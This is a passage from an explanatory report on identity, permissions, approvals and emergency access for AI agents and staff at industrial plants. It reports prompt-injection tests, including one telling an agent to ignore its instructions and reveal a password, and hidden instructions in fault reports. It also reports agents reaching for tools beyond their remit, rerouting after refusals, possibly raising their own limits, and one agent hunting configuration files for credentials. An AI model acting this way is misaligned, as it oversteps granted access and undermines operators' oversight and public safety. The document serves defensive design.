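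Detection can also come before the harmful change, which leaves far more time to respond. If someone at the smaller Polish plant had noticed the controller's default account in use on the second day of the week-long intrusion, the plant would have had days to act.

### What keeps working after an account is closed

Revoking access often takes longer than it appears to. After the identity administrator disables an account, a program that checks tokens without contacting a central service will keep accepting the account's existing tokens until they expire. The delay is at most ten minutes with ten-minute tokens, but with eight-hour tokens, chosen so that operators log in once per shift, it could reach eight hours, twice as long as the tank lasts. Checking every request centrally removes the delay but makes the plant depend on one more computer, and no requests go through if that computer fails.

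Programs also store permission decisions. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a customer-support agent that checks its permissions at start-up and then relies on the stored result. An attacker who takes over one of the agent's components can use sensitive account functions that should require a fresh check each time.

Withdrawing access is harder when agents hand work to other agents. Zhou and Zhang point out that a helper agent may carry on after the agent that started it has changed plans, and that saved results can remain available after the right to see the originals has ended. If the shift operator loses her access at noon, a scaling change that the maintenance agent queued for her at eleven should not run at two. But cancelling everything connected to her could also disrupt a colleague who is using the same helper. Zhou and Zhang describe a system, VERA, that treats each delegation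 as a link in a graph. It removes the operator's link and lets the helper keep its access as long as an independent, valid link remains.

Suppose the controls engineer leaves. Closing her two personal accounts is easy, but she also knows the shared control-room password, the passwords of several service accounts and perhaps the default password on an old controller. She may also have set up an agent that still runs under her name. Without a vault, someone has to change each shared password on every device and tell everyone who uses it. Busy plants put this off, even where the law sets a deadline. The delay is a risk because people who have left can still do harm, as a former contractor did by causing the Maroochy sewage spills.

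AI agents have no resignation date to prompt an access check, so a team may try one for a month, lose interest and leave its key active. NIST warns that other agents may find such orphaned credentials and use them to gain wider permissions. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends regularly comparing the registry with the agents actually running. It is worth looking for both registered agents that have stopped running, whose keys need cancelling, and unregistered agents that are still running, which may belong to an intruder.

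### When automatic lockout is dangerous

The FBI recommends revoking access automatically, which cuts decision time to almost nothing, but in a running plant this can cause the harm it is meant to prevent. CISA warns that badly scoped blocking may interfere with operators' work or compromise safety-critical processes, and that aggressive isolation can lead to safety incidents or a shutdown. An intruder could also trigger a lockout deliberately by entering wrong passwords until the system shuts out the staff.

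The risk differs by identity, so using one rule for all of them would be a mistake. The following might be sensible defaults for the water works.

| Identity | Effect of automatic withdrawal | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor support | A repair stops halfway | Withdraw at once, then check the state of the equipment |
| Maintenance agent | Fault-finding stops | Withdraw at once and cancel its queued work |
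| Optimiser service account | The controller holds the last dose it received | Withdraw and switch to a fixed, approved dose |
| Sensor-data service account | The optimiser works from old readings | Withdraw only together with the optimiser |
| Shift operator | Possibly nobody can run the pumps | Alert a second person and keep local controls working |

The optimiser needs the fixed dose because an attacker may have set the last dose it sent. For the shift operator, the works would accept some extra risk of intrusion to keep a person at the controls, with an emergency account in reserve. That choice is easier to justify if her login works only from inside the control room.

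## Deciding what each identity may do

Once the water works has established that a request comes from the maintenance agent, acting for the shift operator, it still has to decide whether to allow it. The usual principle is least privilege, giving each identity only the permissions its task needs. Those needs change with the time of day and the state of the equipment. For an AI agent, they also depend on how the agent chooses to do the task.

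### Permissions by role

A power company with thousands of employees and devices can't keep an access matrix up to date by hand, the way one administrator can when it has only eight rows. Under role-based access control, an administrator attaches permissions to a role and then assigns people or programs to it. When a controls engineer leaves, the administrator removes one assignment instead of dozens of permissions.

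The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), a standards body, defines common roles for the power sector in IEC 62351-8. The second edition, *Power systems management and associated information exchange* (2026), appeared in July. It applies to people, automated systems and software, so an AI agent can hold a role just as an engineer can. Products must support a set of pre-defined roles, including VIEWER and SECADM, the security administrator.

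A manual from Hitachi Energy describes what several of these roles can do in FOXMAN-UN, the company's network management software. Other vendors may give the same roles different permissions.

| Role | Permissions in FOXMAN-UN | Nearest identity at the water works |
|---|---|---|
| OPERATOR | Basic maintenance and network monitoring | Shift operator |
| ENGINEER | Full access to equipment, except security features | Controls engineer |
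| INSTALLER | Distributes software and manages its installation | Vendor support |
| SECADM | Manages users, roles and credentials | Identity administrator |

The division between the ENGINEER and SECADM roles matters most because it stops the person with the widest access to the equipment from expanding that access.

The 2026 edition no longer lists what each role may do to each piece of equipment. IEC moved those lists to separate documents so that the roles would work with more protocols. The document for IEC 61850, a family of standards widely used in substations, was still in preparation when the edition came out. An auditor who sees that someone has the OPERATOR role therefore has to look elsewhere to learn which breakers that person can open.

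Standard roles also fit some companies badly. IEC's earlier technical report, *Power systems management and associated information exchange* (2018), acknowledged that the mandatory roles were not always sufficient and that utilities were likely to have their own. The new edition supports two ways of defining a custom role, either by listing its permissions or by restricting those of an existing role. Listing permissions is safer for an AI agent, because a forgotten permission only stops the agent from doing part of its job. Restricting an existing role is quicker, but anything the administrator forgets to restrict stays allowed.

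### A test of roles with industrial AI agents

In *Securing AI Agents*, Ganie (2025) proposed role-based control for the agents on MYWAI, an industrial AI platform. Each person who uses the agents has exactly one of three roles: Admin, User or Client. The agents themselves have no roles. Ganie simulated 200 sessions, 50 of which contained forbidden requests, such as a client trying to reconfigure an agent. Ganie also made 30 separate prompt injection attempts.

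| Access control | Forbidden requests blocked | Successful injections | Average response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 50 | 22 of 30 | 32 ms |
| Roles | 44 of 50 | 6 of 30 | 41 ms |
| Roles and two-step login | 49 of 50 | 1 of 30 | 55 ms |

These results are hard to interpret. Checking a role is a simple lookup, so it should have blocked all 50 forbidden requests, and Ganie doesn't explain why six got through. It is also unclear why a second login step would reduce prompt injection, since the model receives the same text however its user logged in. The attacks were typed requests, such as telling the agent to ignore its instructions and reveal a password. But if a shift operator asked for a summary of a fault report that had been tampered with to include a hidden instruction, the operator would pass both checks and the agent would still read the instruction.

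Ganie also gives a formula for choosing each user's role, but as written it would make everyone an administrator. It adds up the risk of all the permissions outside a role and favours the role with the lowest total. A role that includes every permission has none outside it, so its total is zero. The formula's other term, the cost of maintaining the roles, doesn't change this because it is the same whoever holds them.

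Checking the role of the person behind a request still helps against confused-deputy attacks. But the agents in Ganie's tests only looked up manuals, sensor data and answers to questions. None controlled equipment, so the tests can't show how well role checks would protect a plant.

### Attributes and the state of the plant

A role describes a job and leaves out the circumstances. The controls engineer at the works has to load new programs into the dosing controller, but not from a hotel at 3 a.m. while the only working pump depends on it. Attribute-based access control can take such circumstances into account. It uses facts about the identity, the object, the action and the surroundings, which engineers call attributes. Gstür, Keppler and colleagues (2026), in *RTS-ABAC*, point out that a role is one such fact, so role-based control is a special, limited case of attribute-based control.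 A rule for the works could be:

allow if role = controls engineer, action = load program, object = dosing controller, location = control room, standby pump = running

Location is a common attribute in access rules for plants, but a rule based on it can have gaps. *Automated fixing of access policy implementation in Industrial Networked Systems* (2017) describes a small plant with two rooms. A user has to be in room A to log in to the computer there. The controller is in room B, but a user who has already logged in to another machine may be able to reach it over the network without entering the room. Whoever writes the rule therefore has to account for network connections as well as physical access.

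The last condition in the example rule, that the standby pump is running, depends on the state of the plant. IEC's 2018 report included limits tied to operating conditions, and the 2026 edition has a clause on operational states. Such rules can solve problems that roles can't. For example, the maintenance agent can change the dose by editing the sensor scaling. The works could let it edit the scaling only while the optimiser is off and the controller holds a fixed dose. The edit would then have no immediate effect on the water, and the process engineer could compare the sensor with a laboratory sample before switching the optimiser back on.

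A drawback of state-based rules is that every fact they use must be protected. If the agent could switch off the optimiser by itself, it could satisfy its own condition. Someone who could falsify the signal that the standby pump is running could allow a program change at a dangerous moment. Each attribute therefore adds an arrow to the graph of authority, from whoever can alter that attribute.

Facts can also arrive late. Gstür and colleagues build on work by Burmester, Magkos and Chrissikopoulos, who warned that a system may fail to deal with a dangerous event in time if the attribute values it needs are missing. Somebody has to decide in advance what the system does when a value is missing. At the works, refusing a program change because a reading is missing does little harm, but refusing to let the operator stop the chlorine pump could be dangerous. The stop command therefore shouldn't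 depend on a live reading.

Speed is the other difficulty. A chlorine pump can easily wait a few seconds, but the most urgent messages in a substation, such as the order to open a breaker during a fault, must arrive within 3 milliseconds. Gstür and colleagues put a small checking device on the connection to each piece of substation equipment and left the slow evaluation of rules to a server. The device also works with equipment already installed. In laboratory tests, up to 99.82% of packets made the round trip in under 6 milliseconds. Even in the best case, about one packet in 550 took longer, and a grid operator would want to know what happens if that packet carries the order to open a breaker.

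### Four families of control for AI agents

Anyone who sets permissions by role or attribute has to know beforehand what a task involves, but an AI agent works that out as it goes. In their November 2026 survey, Zhou and Zhang sort recent methods for controlling agents into four families and identify what the protection in each one depends on.

| Family | What it does | At the water works | What it relies on |
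|---|---|---|---|
| Policy specification and derivation | Turns a task or written rule into limits that software can check | "Investigate the alarm" becomes permission to read three sensors | An accurate translation and trustworthy information about the task |
| Identity and delegation | Establishes who acts for whom and how much authority passes on | The agent acts for the shift operator on one job | Sound identity records, correct token checks and current records of withdrawn access |
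| Action and resource enforcement | Checks operations before they take effect | Software in front of the controller checks each new dose | No route around the check, and a correct account of what each command does |
| Information-flow control | Tracks where data came from and what it may influence | Text from a fault report can't supply a dose | Accurate labels and sound rules for exceptions |

The families cover different weaknesses, so a plant would want all four. Information-flow control could catch an instruction hidden in a fault report, but not an agent's miscalculation of the dose. A check on the dose catches some miscalculations, provided the agent can't bypass the check to reach the controller.

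Restrictions can also get lost between one system and the next. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a user who allows an agent to send one summary to one person. The system records this correctly but then issues a credential that only says "may send mail". The mail service checks the credential, finds it valid and would deliver anything to anyone. Industrial equipment makes this worse. The works may approve "raise the dose by at most 10% an hour", but the controller only understands "write this number to this memory location". The 10% has to be enforced before the command reaches the controller. Zhou and Zhang express the general requirement as a relation between two sets:

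effects the controls allow ⊆ effects the approved policy allows

Controls that block too much still satisfy this relation, but they also prevent some useful work. To check the relation, engineers need an accurate description of everything a command can do, and they must update it when the vendor changes the software. For example, if a new version of a "read sensor" tool also recalibrates the sensor, an identity that was only permitted to read the sensor can now change its calibration.

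The survey's most original point is that least privilege starts with the choice of plan. Suppose the maintenance agent has to check whether a chlorine sensor is faulty. It could change the scaling and watch how the optimiser responds, or it could compare the readings with a recent laboratory sample. Only the first plan needs write access. An administrator who sees only that plan might grant exactly the permissions it requires and still give the agent more access than the task needs. Zhou and Zhang suggest letting agents explore with limited access, look for a plan that fits the permissions they already have, and ask for more only if they find none.

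### The intersection rule at Microsoft

Very few organisations have published results from agents working under such controls in live infrastructure. One detailed account, by six Microsoft employees, is *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (Malik, Jayasinghe and colleagues, 2026). It describes a system for agents that diagnose faults in the network linking a cloud provider's data centres.

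Each request carries three things: a token from the person the agent is acting for, the agent's own identity, and the circumstances, such as the incident that prompted the request. The system allows only what all three permit:

effective permission = user's permissions ∩ agent's permissions ∩ what the situation permits

An agent working for a senior engineer doesn't acquire all of the engineer's permissions, and a junior colleague doesn't gain extra permissions by using an agent that has broad ones. A request can also fail because the incident has closed, even if the person and the agent would both normally have permission.

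After confirming the identities, the software checks five layers in order and refuses any request that fails one of them. The right-hand column shows how the layers might work for chlorine dosing.

| Layer | Example at Microsoft | Possible equivalent at the water works |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Platform | Membership of a security group | The agent is in the works' registry |
| 2. Tool | May use the network map but not the gateway to devices | May use the dosing service but not the controller's programming tool |
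| 3. Function | May read device details but not change the configuration | May change the dose but not its permitted range |
| 4. Parameter | May not name a production environment | New dose within 10% of the present one |
| 5. Context | Only during an active incident, and at most ten devices | Only during an open job, with the chlorine analyser working |

Agents can read from the core platform and from network devices but can't write to either. When an agent concludes that something needs fixing, it hands the job to a playbook, a fixed sequence of steps that people have written, reviewed and tested. The playbook runs under its own identity, with permission for the changes it was built to make. Agents also can't start the procedure by which several people approve a high-risk change.

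Each team writes the access rules for the tools it owns, in files that colleagues review. After Microsoft moved to this arrangement in the fourth month, the median time to change a rule fell from 5.3 days to 0.8, and conflicts between rules fell from 8.2 to 1.4 a month. Malik and colleagues note that the arrangement assumes each team knows enough about security to write good rules.

### How far the Microsoft results go

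Over eight months, the system governed more than 20 agents and more than 60 playbooks. Malik and colleagues report no unauthorised writes. The system blocked all 47 detected attempts by agents to exceed their permissions, and it refused 0.3% of legitimate requests. Checking a request took 3.2 milliseconds on average, and 99% of checks finished within 8.1 milliseconds.

The agents had no permission to write to the core systems, so the absence of unauthorised writes mainly shows that the software enforced this ban. It can't show how agents would behave if they could write. If an agent picked the wrong playbook and the playbook broke something, every write would still count as authorised, and Malik and colleagues don't report how often playbooks caused harm. An attempt that the system failed to notice would be missing from both the 47 and the count of unauthorised writes. Malik and colleagues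 also built the system they were judging, so an outside test would be valuable.

The paper also gives inconsistent figures for the amount of work. Its abstract mentions thousands of operations a day, but its results table lists 450 a day for all the agents together, or about 109,000 over eight months. Elsewhere it reports 3,558 agent messages and 1,474 playbook runs in the measurement period. These may be counts of different things, since one message can lead to many operations, but the paper doesn't explain how they relate. Depending on which count is used, the 47 blocked attempts would be about one in 2,300 operations or one in 76 messages.

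A plant also differs from a cloud network, where engineers can usually reverse a bad change to a router. A water works can't recall water that has reached the taps. A delay of 3 to 8 milliseconds is trivial for chlorine dosing but would exceed the limit for a substation's fastest messages. The optimiser at the works wouldn't fit Microsoft's categories very well either. It has to write a new dose every few minutes, so it can't be a read-only agent, and nobody can review a learned model line by line as they would a playbook.

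Microsoft's agents could also write to telemetry, the stream of measurements from the network, subject to each tool's rules. That permission would be dangerous at the water works, because the optimiser calculates the dose from measurements. A plant that copied the design would have to treat its sensor data as one of the core systems.

Some of the practical findings are more likely to carry over. Agents regularly tried to use tools outside their remit because they hallucinated abilities, so the system had to refuse anything not expressly allowed. The person behind a request also had to be logged in, which caused trouble when a fault occurred at night. A control room is staffed at all hours, but if everyone uses the shared "operator" login, the system can't determine whose permissions to apply.

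### A request for more chlorine

To illustrate the intersection rule, suppose the works lets the maintenance agent adjust the dose on the shift operator's behalf. (A cautious works might not, since the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend using such agents only for low-risk tasks.) The operator may set any dose from 0.5 to 2.0 mg/L, and the agent may change the dose by at most 10% an hour. The situation must also permit the change, which requires an open job and a working analyser.

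With the dose at 0.95 mg/L, the agent may choose from:

[0.5, 2.0] ∩ [0.9 × 0.95, 1.1 × 0.95] = [0.855, 1.045]

If the operator asks the agent for 1.8 mg/L, the software refuses, although she could set that dose herself. If the dose were already 1.9 mg/L, the agent's limit would allow 2.09, but the operator's limit would cap the dose at 2.0.

The rule has a weakness that appears only over several hours. The table shows what happens if the agent takes the largest permitted step every hour, either up or down.

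| Hours | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising dose (mg/L) | 0.95 | 1.045 | 1.15 | 1.26 | 1.39 | 1.53 | 1.68 | 1.85 |
| Falling dose (mg/L) | 0.95 | 0.855 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.505 | 0.50 |

Seven permitted steps raise the dose to 1.85 mg/L, higher than the 1.8 mg/L the software refused at the start. Lowering the dose in permitted steps is worse, because almost no residual is left after six hours. An operator who saw only the latest step might not be alarmed.

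The works therefore also needs a cumulative limit, like the one on the air-handling plant described earlier. This limit could keep the agent's dose within 20% of normal, between 0.76 and 1.14 mg/L. At the lower end, the treated water would still contain 0.26 mg/L of chlorine, above the common minimum of 0.2 mg/L.

The 20% limit has to be measured from a fixed value that only a person can change, such as a normal dose approved by the process engineer. If the software instead compares each new dose with the dose 24 hours earlier, the agent can raise the dose by 20% every day and reach 1.97 mg/L after four days.

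A cumulative limit will sometimes prevent the agent from making a change the works needs. If a storm doubled the chlorine demand to 1.0 mg/L, the works would need a dose of about 1.45 mg/L to keep its usual residual. The agent would have to stop at 1.14 mg/L, leaving only 0.14 mg/L in the water, and call the operator. That is reasonable as long as somebody answers, so the software should alert the operator well before the agent reaches the limit.

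The software that checks the commands has to keep the running total, because an agent's account of its past actions is unreliable. Microsoft's fourth layer, as described, couldn't do this because it looks for patterns in text. Such patterns can recognise a forbidden name but can't compare a new dose with the current one. Malik and colleagues acknowledge that they can't express every restriction.

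Several agents can also exceed a limit together. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent that may buy one item and asks two other agents to buy it. If each of them may buy one item, they can buy two without breaking their own limits. Similarly, two helpers that may each raise the dose by 10% could bring it to 1.15 mg/L within an hour. They need a shared allowance, and the software has to check it and reserve part of it in one indivisible step so that the helpers can't both claim the same remainder.

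Lost replies cause a similar problem. Suppose the agent sends "raise the dose by 10%" and gets no answer. If the controller received the command, sending it again raises the dose by 21% in total. "Set the dose to 1.045" is safer because repeating it changes nothing. Even this may not be enough with an AI agent, which Zhou and Zhang note may respond to a timeout by making a new plan with different values or tools. The works should treat the allowance as used until it has read the dose back from the controller.

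### Handovers and an agent's own permissions

The maintenance agent may start a helper agent to do part of its job. The helper's permissions should fit inside the agent's, just as the agent's fit inside the operator's:

helper's permissions ⊆ agent's permissions ⊆ operator's permissions

If the helper could set any dose up to 2.0 mg/L, the agent could exceed its 10% limit by asking the helper to set the dose. Permissions should usually narrow at each step, because each helper does a smaller part of the job and is further from the person who knows what the job is for. A helper that only has to read the chlorine analyser needs only read access, for a few minutes. If someone tricks it with a hidden instruction, it can't change the dose.

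Cryptographic tokens can prevent a helper from adding to the permissions it received, but they can't ensure that those permissions were right. Zhou and Zhang observe that some systems let an AI model choose the permissions. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends that every delegation have an expiry time and a record of who granted what to whom. An investigator can use that record to trace the helper's authority back to the operator.

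Microsoft's playbooks let an agent that can't write hand its work to a script that can, which seems to break the rule. This is safe only while the script does one narrow job. If the works has a playbook that switches from a failed dosing pump to the standby, an agent that runs it at the wrong moment causes a nuisance. A playbook that accepted any dose from the agent would in effect give the agent permission to write the dose, so it would need the same hourly and cumulative limits.

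No agent should be able to edit its own permissions. An agent that can raise its hourly limit from 10% to 100% has no real limit. Even without bad intentions, it might raise the limit if the software kept refusing its commands to clear a low-chlorine alarm, because that may look like the quickest way to finish the job. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend prohibiting agents from changing their own privileges.

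That ban has to cover indirect routes too. The agent shouldn't be able to edit the file containing its limits, reset the running total, change the approved normal dose, or register a new agent with wider permissions. Microsoft keeps its access rules in a shared repository, and its agents may write to some corporate and software-development tools. If an agent could reach that repository, it would still need reviewers to approve any change to the rules, but an approved change takes effect in under 30 seconds. That speed helps when someone needs to remove a permission, but a plant would do better to send any change that gives an agent more power through management of change first.

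## Approvals, two-person rules and emergency access

Access rules determine whether the process engineer may change the weight in the optimiser's objective, but not whether the new weight is sensible. Plants rely on other people to judge that. Separation of duties assigns proposing, approving, carrying out and checking a change to different people, so that a careless or dishonest employee, or a thief impersonating one, can't complete a harmful change alone.

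Suppose the process engineer at the water works proposes lowering the weight from 10 to 8, which should reduce the dose from 0.95 to 0.94 mg/L. The operations manager approves the change, the controls engineer enters it, and the shift operator checks that the dose settles at 0.94. At present the process engineer could skip all three colleagues, because the access matrix lets her write the objective directly. To enforce the separation, the works would have to remove that permission and set the software to reject any new weight without a recorded approval.

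AI agents can divide work in the same way. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends separate agents for planning, reading and acting. It suggests that several agents approve moderate-risk actions and that a person also approve the riskiest ones. A second agent running the same model adds little protection, because text that fools the first will probably fool it too. A different model should do better, because no attack in the simulated nuclear control room worked against all four models tested. The Directorate also says that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. Microsoft goes further and bars its agents from starting multi-party approvals.

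### Management of change for AI

An industrial management-of-change review covers engineering, safety, physical demands, operations and maintenance. CISA wants changes to access rules, which would include an agent's permissions, to go through the same review. Reviewers used to judging pumps and controller programs need different evidence for AI. The table lists evidence they might ask for at the water works.

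| Proposed change | Engineering | Safety | Operations | Maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New model version | Old and new models' doses on the same past data, storms included | Doses when a sensor fails or reads falsely | How to restore the old version, and how fast | What the vendor changed, and when to retest |
| Weight from 10 to 8 | Calculated dose of 0.94 mg/L | Residual at high and low chlorine demand | Which alarm would reveal a mistake | Who reviews the weight if chlorine prices change |
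| Upper dose limit from 2.0 to 2.5 mg/L | Past days when 2.0 was too little | Highest possible residual at normal demand, 2.0 mg/L instead of 1.5 | Who may use the extra range | Pump capacity and wear |
| Permission for an agent to edit sensor scaling | Why reading the scaling isn't enough | Largest dose change a wrong value could cause | How to withdraw the permission during a shift | Expiry date and responsible employee |

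The review of physical demands matters less for software, though somebody should check that the existing computer can run a new model fast enough.

A new model version is the hardest of these changes to judge. Anyone can recalculate the effect of a new weight in a minute, but a retrained model may behave differently in conditions that nobody thought to test. CISA advises trying AI on test equipment first, then on realistic systems outside production, and setting thresholds at which the plant returns to conventional control. The works could also run the new model beside the old one for a month, recording its doses without sending them to the controller. Reviewers would learn little about storms from a dry month, so they would still need the replay of past data. They should approve one exact file, identified by a cryptographic fingerprint, so that the vendor can't install a later version under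 the same approval.

These reviews take longer than ordinary software updates, and CISA recommends a faster procedure for security flaws that attackers are already exploiting. If an AI vendor sends a new model every week, a small board will either fall behind or stop reading the submissions. The works could give routine approval to versions whose doses stay within 0.05 mg/L of the old model's when both are run on data from a fixed set of past days. Anyone who could edit that data could get a bad model approved, so it would need as much protection as the model.

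### Dual approval and shared weaknesses

Under dual approval, the software won't carry out an action until two authorised people have agreed to it. IEC 62443-3-3, an international standard for control system security, requires this option for actions that could seriously affect an industrial process, but only at level 4, the highest of its four security levels. The levels describe what a system can do, so a plant can buy a level 4 system and leave dual approval switched off.

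How much a second approver adds depends on whether one event can compromise both. Suppose each approver's account has a 2% chance of compromise in a given year. If the two are independent, the chance that both fail is

0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004, or 0.04%.

Now suppose that both accounts are in one directory, and that there is a separate 1% chance of an intruder taking over the directory and with it both accounts. The total becomes

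0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0004 ≈ 0.0104, or about 1.04%.

This 1.04% risk is 26 times the risk with independent accounts. A third approver in the same directory would lower it only to 1.00%, while halving the chance of a directory compromise would lower it to 0.54%. A plant with money for one improvement should protect the directory before adding approvers. These numbers are invented, and they slightly overstate the danger because an intruder needs both accounts at the same time, not just in the same year.

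The approvers need separate devices. If both approve from the control-room workstation, malicious software on it can use their logged-in sessions to approve any change. Each could instead use a different computer and sign with a private key on a hardware token.

The two approvers also need separate administrators, or at least an administrator who can't replace both tokens alone. Otherwise, someone who stole one administrator account could supply both approvals. Keeping the office and plant directories separate, as CISA advises, stops an attacker in the office network from reaching the approvers, but it doesn't help against someone who already controls the plant's directory.

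Separate information is the easiest of these to overlook. If both approvers read only the maintenance agent's summary of its proposed scaling change, an error in that summary misleads both. One approver could read the agent's evidence while the other checks the sensor against a fresh laboratory sample. CISA similarly recommends training staff to check AI output against other sensors and their own senses.

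### Access for one task and a limited time

An approval can also cover a period of access. CISA recommends just-in-time access, which gives someone a privilege only when they need it and for a short time. If the vendor needs two hours a month to maintain the optimiser, its account has to be active for 24 of the year's 8,760 hours, or about 0.3%. Someone who steals the vendor's password must then use it during one of those periods or persuade staff to open another. Staff should therefore confirm each request by calling a number they already have. The Australian Signals Directorate applies the same idea to agents, recommending that their credentials expire when a job ends and that any extra rights granted for part of the job be removed as soon as that part is done.

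A controller program that a technician loads at 2:30 p.m. keeps running after her access window closes at 4 p.m., so somebody still has to check the work. A window that closes in the middle of a repair can also leave equipment in a worse state than before, so the plant needs a quick way to extend it. CISA warns that slow access encourages staff to set up unofficial access routes, which no approval process would cover.

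### How well people catch bad requests

All these arrangements depend on approvers noticing when something is wrong. Research on automation in process control gives reason to doubt that they will. In one laboratory experiment, 24 people ran a simulated plant with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. The researchers sometimes made the aid's advice wrong, and recorded which readings participants consulted before accepting it. Participants checked too little, and their checking was especially poor when they followed wrong advice. Related experiments found that some people looked at every reading they needed and still followed the wrong advice.

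The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They corrected fewer of the system's errors when a correction took more work, and also when they had a more favourable view of AI. In a control room, requiring a form to refuse a request but only one click to approve it therefore encourages people to approve.

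Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest recent measurement of approvals for AI agents. Users of the company's own coding agent approved 97% of permission requests. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of requests if only 1% were dangerous. Anthropic therefore had an outside firm replace one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of 1,053 paid testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

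An automated checker blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers refused only 6 of the 116 it missed. If human and machine errors had been unrelated, the testers would have refused about 16. Adding their decisions to the checker's would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%, so a person and a program can tend to miss the same commands, much as two people can.

Anthropic used these results to justify making the checker the default, and the testers had no projects of their own at stake. The company still tells users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of the checker missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, and says the checker is no substitute for careful human review of such infrastructure. It is unclear whether approvers at a plant would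 review carefully or click through requests as the testers did. Plant approvers would see fewer requests and know the equipment better, but nobody seems to have repeated the experiment in a control room.

People may do better with everyday actions whose consequences they understand. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, gave people from outside the software industry a simulated assistant that took 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond its task. The 34 participants who decided on every action approved 40.3% of those 7. Another 35 first set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, then approved 66.8% of the excessive actions they were asked about. The comparison is imperfect because Yan recruited some of the second group later, and that group saw only the requests its rules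 passed on. Still, a plant that sets every risky action to "ask the operator" leaves operators to make those decisions during a shift.

Even reviewers with time to investigate miss many problems. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people who knew at least basic Python to complete programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced hidden defects. Participants fixed 28 of 71 defects. In 79% of the misses, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5, so asking approvers whether they are sure would achieve little. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others.

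A second reviewer would help less than the average suggests, and may help least on the changes that most need one. If two people independently caught defects at this study's average rate of 39%, both would miss 37% of them. But the rate ranged from 75% on the easiest task to 8% on the hardest, where two reviewers would both miss the defect about 85% of the time.

People are more careful after they have seen a failure, but the effect may not last. Operators in the process-control experiments relied less blindly on the aid if it had failed during their training. In the programming study, participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a faultless task came in between. The last figure comes from six people. If the pattern holds, a plant that tests its approvers with planted bad requests should do so often.

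### What an approval request should show

Better approval requests could prevent some of these failures. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with AI agents and users' files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, users had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts. In 31, the prompt showed a command without explaining its effect.

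At the water works, "change sensor scaling from 1.0 to 0.5" is an equally poor prompt. The operator needs one she can judge, such as "The chlorine dose will fall from 0.95 to 0.70 mg/L." Separate software should calculate that effect, because the agent may be wrong about it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which examined how software practitioners make these decisions, suggests that prompts should also show whether an action can be undone and, if it can't, give stronger warnings or ask for further confirmation.

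An agent may respond to a refusal by trying another route, as one practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* found after refusing several requests. If the operator rejects the scaling change, for example, the maintenance agent might ask to lower the dose directly. The works should treat a refusal as covering the result as well as the command, and should stop the job after repeated refusals. Anthropic's checker returns control to the user after it blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session.

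### Emergency access

An emergency may not leave time for approval. Suppose a flood raises the chlorine demand at the water works to 2.0 mg/L at 3 a.m. The upper dose limit is also 2.0 mg/L, so even the maximum dose leaves no chlorine in the water entering the tank. The works needs a dose of about 2.45 mg/L, but raising the limit requires two approvals. As in the earlier example, a full tank gives the works about three and a quarter hours before the chlorine residual falls too low. The operator can spend the first 45 minutes phoning approvers. If nobody answers, or the login system has failed, she needs another way to raise the limit.

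CISA calls emergency access "non-negotiable". It recommends documented procedures and, where necessary, short-lived, strictly audited break-glass accounts. IEC 62443-3-3 requires that identity checks not hinder emergency actions. From security level 3 upwards, it also calls for a supervisor override that lasts for a set time or sequence of events.

A sensible arrangement at the works might be as follows:

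1. The manager seals a long random password in a numbered, tamper-evident envelope and locks it in the control room. The account works at a local console even if the network and directory are down.
2. The account can run the pumps and raise the dose limit to 3.0 mg/L. It can't create accounts, delete logs or change safety logic.
3. Logging in sounds an alarm in the control room and alerts the manager. The system copies every action to storage outside the control network.
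4. After four hours the account asks the operator to renew her access. It doesn't cut her off in the middle of the emergency.
5. The next day, the manager compares the log with the operator's account of events, changes the password and seals a new envelope. The old dose limit returns unless a full review approves the new one.

Staff should also practise using the account, since an untested password may turn out not to work.

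People probably abuse emergency access most often for convenience. If ordinary approval takes two days, an engineer may open the envelope to finish a job before the weekend, and a colleague may photograph the password for next time. If nobody changes the password afterwards, the plant has another shared account, with more privileges than most and no second factor. Frequent openings, such as once a month, suggest that the normal approval process is too slow.

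Intruders can exploit the emergency account too. They might lock out the operator to make her open the envelope, then capture the password as she types it. If the account also required a hardware token, the password alone would not be enough to log in. AI agents are another reason to keep the password out of computer files. Anthropic's record of misbehaviour by its own agents includes a case in which an agent met a login error and began searching configuration files for other credentials.

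Access also helps only if the operator still knows how to run the plant. Bainbridge (1983) observed that operators of automated processes usually take over when something has already gone wrong, so they need more skill than average and a lighter workload. CISA warns that reliance on AI can erode manual skills. An operator who has watched the optimiser set every dose for five years may open the envelope correctly but then set the wrong dose.

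### When a process is too fast for approval

An approver has to receive the request, understand it and answer before the delay causes harm. When that isn't possible, people have to decide in advance what is allowed.

| Action | Time available | When people decide |
|---|---|---|
| Open a breaker during an electrical fault | Milliseconds | When they approve the protection settings |
| Send the optimiser's next dose | About five minutes | When they approve its model, objective and range |
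| Change the sensor scaling while the dose is fixed | Hours | Before each change |
| Install a new model version | Days or weeks | After a full review |

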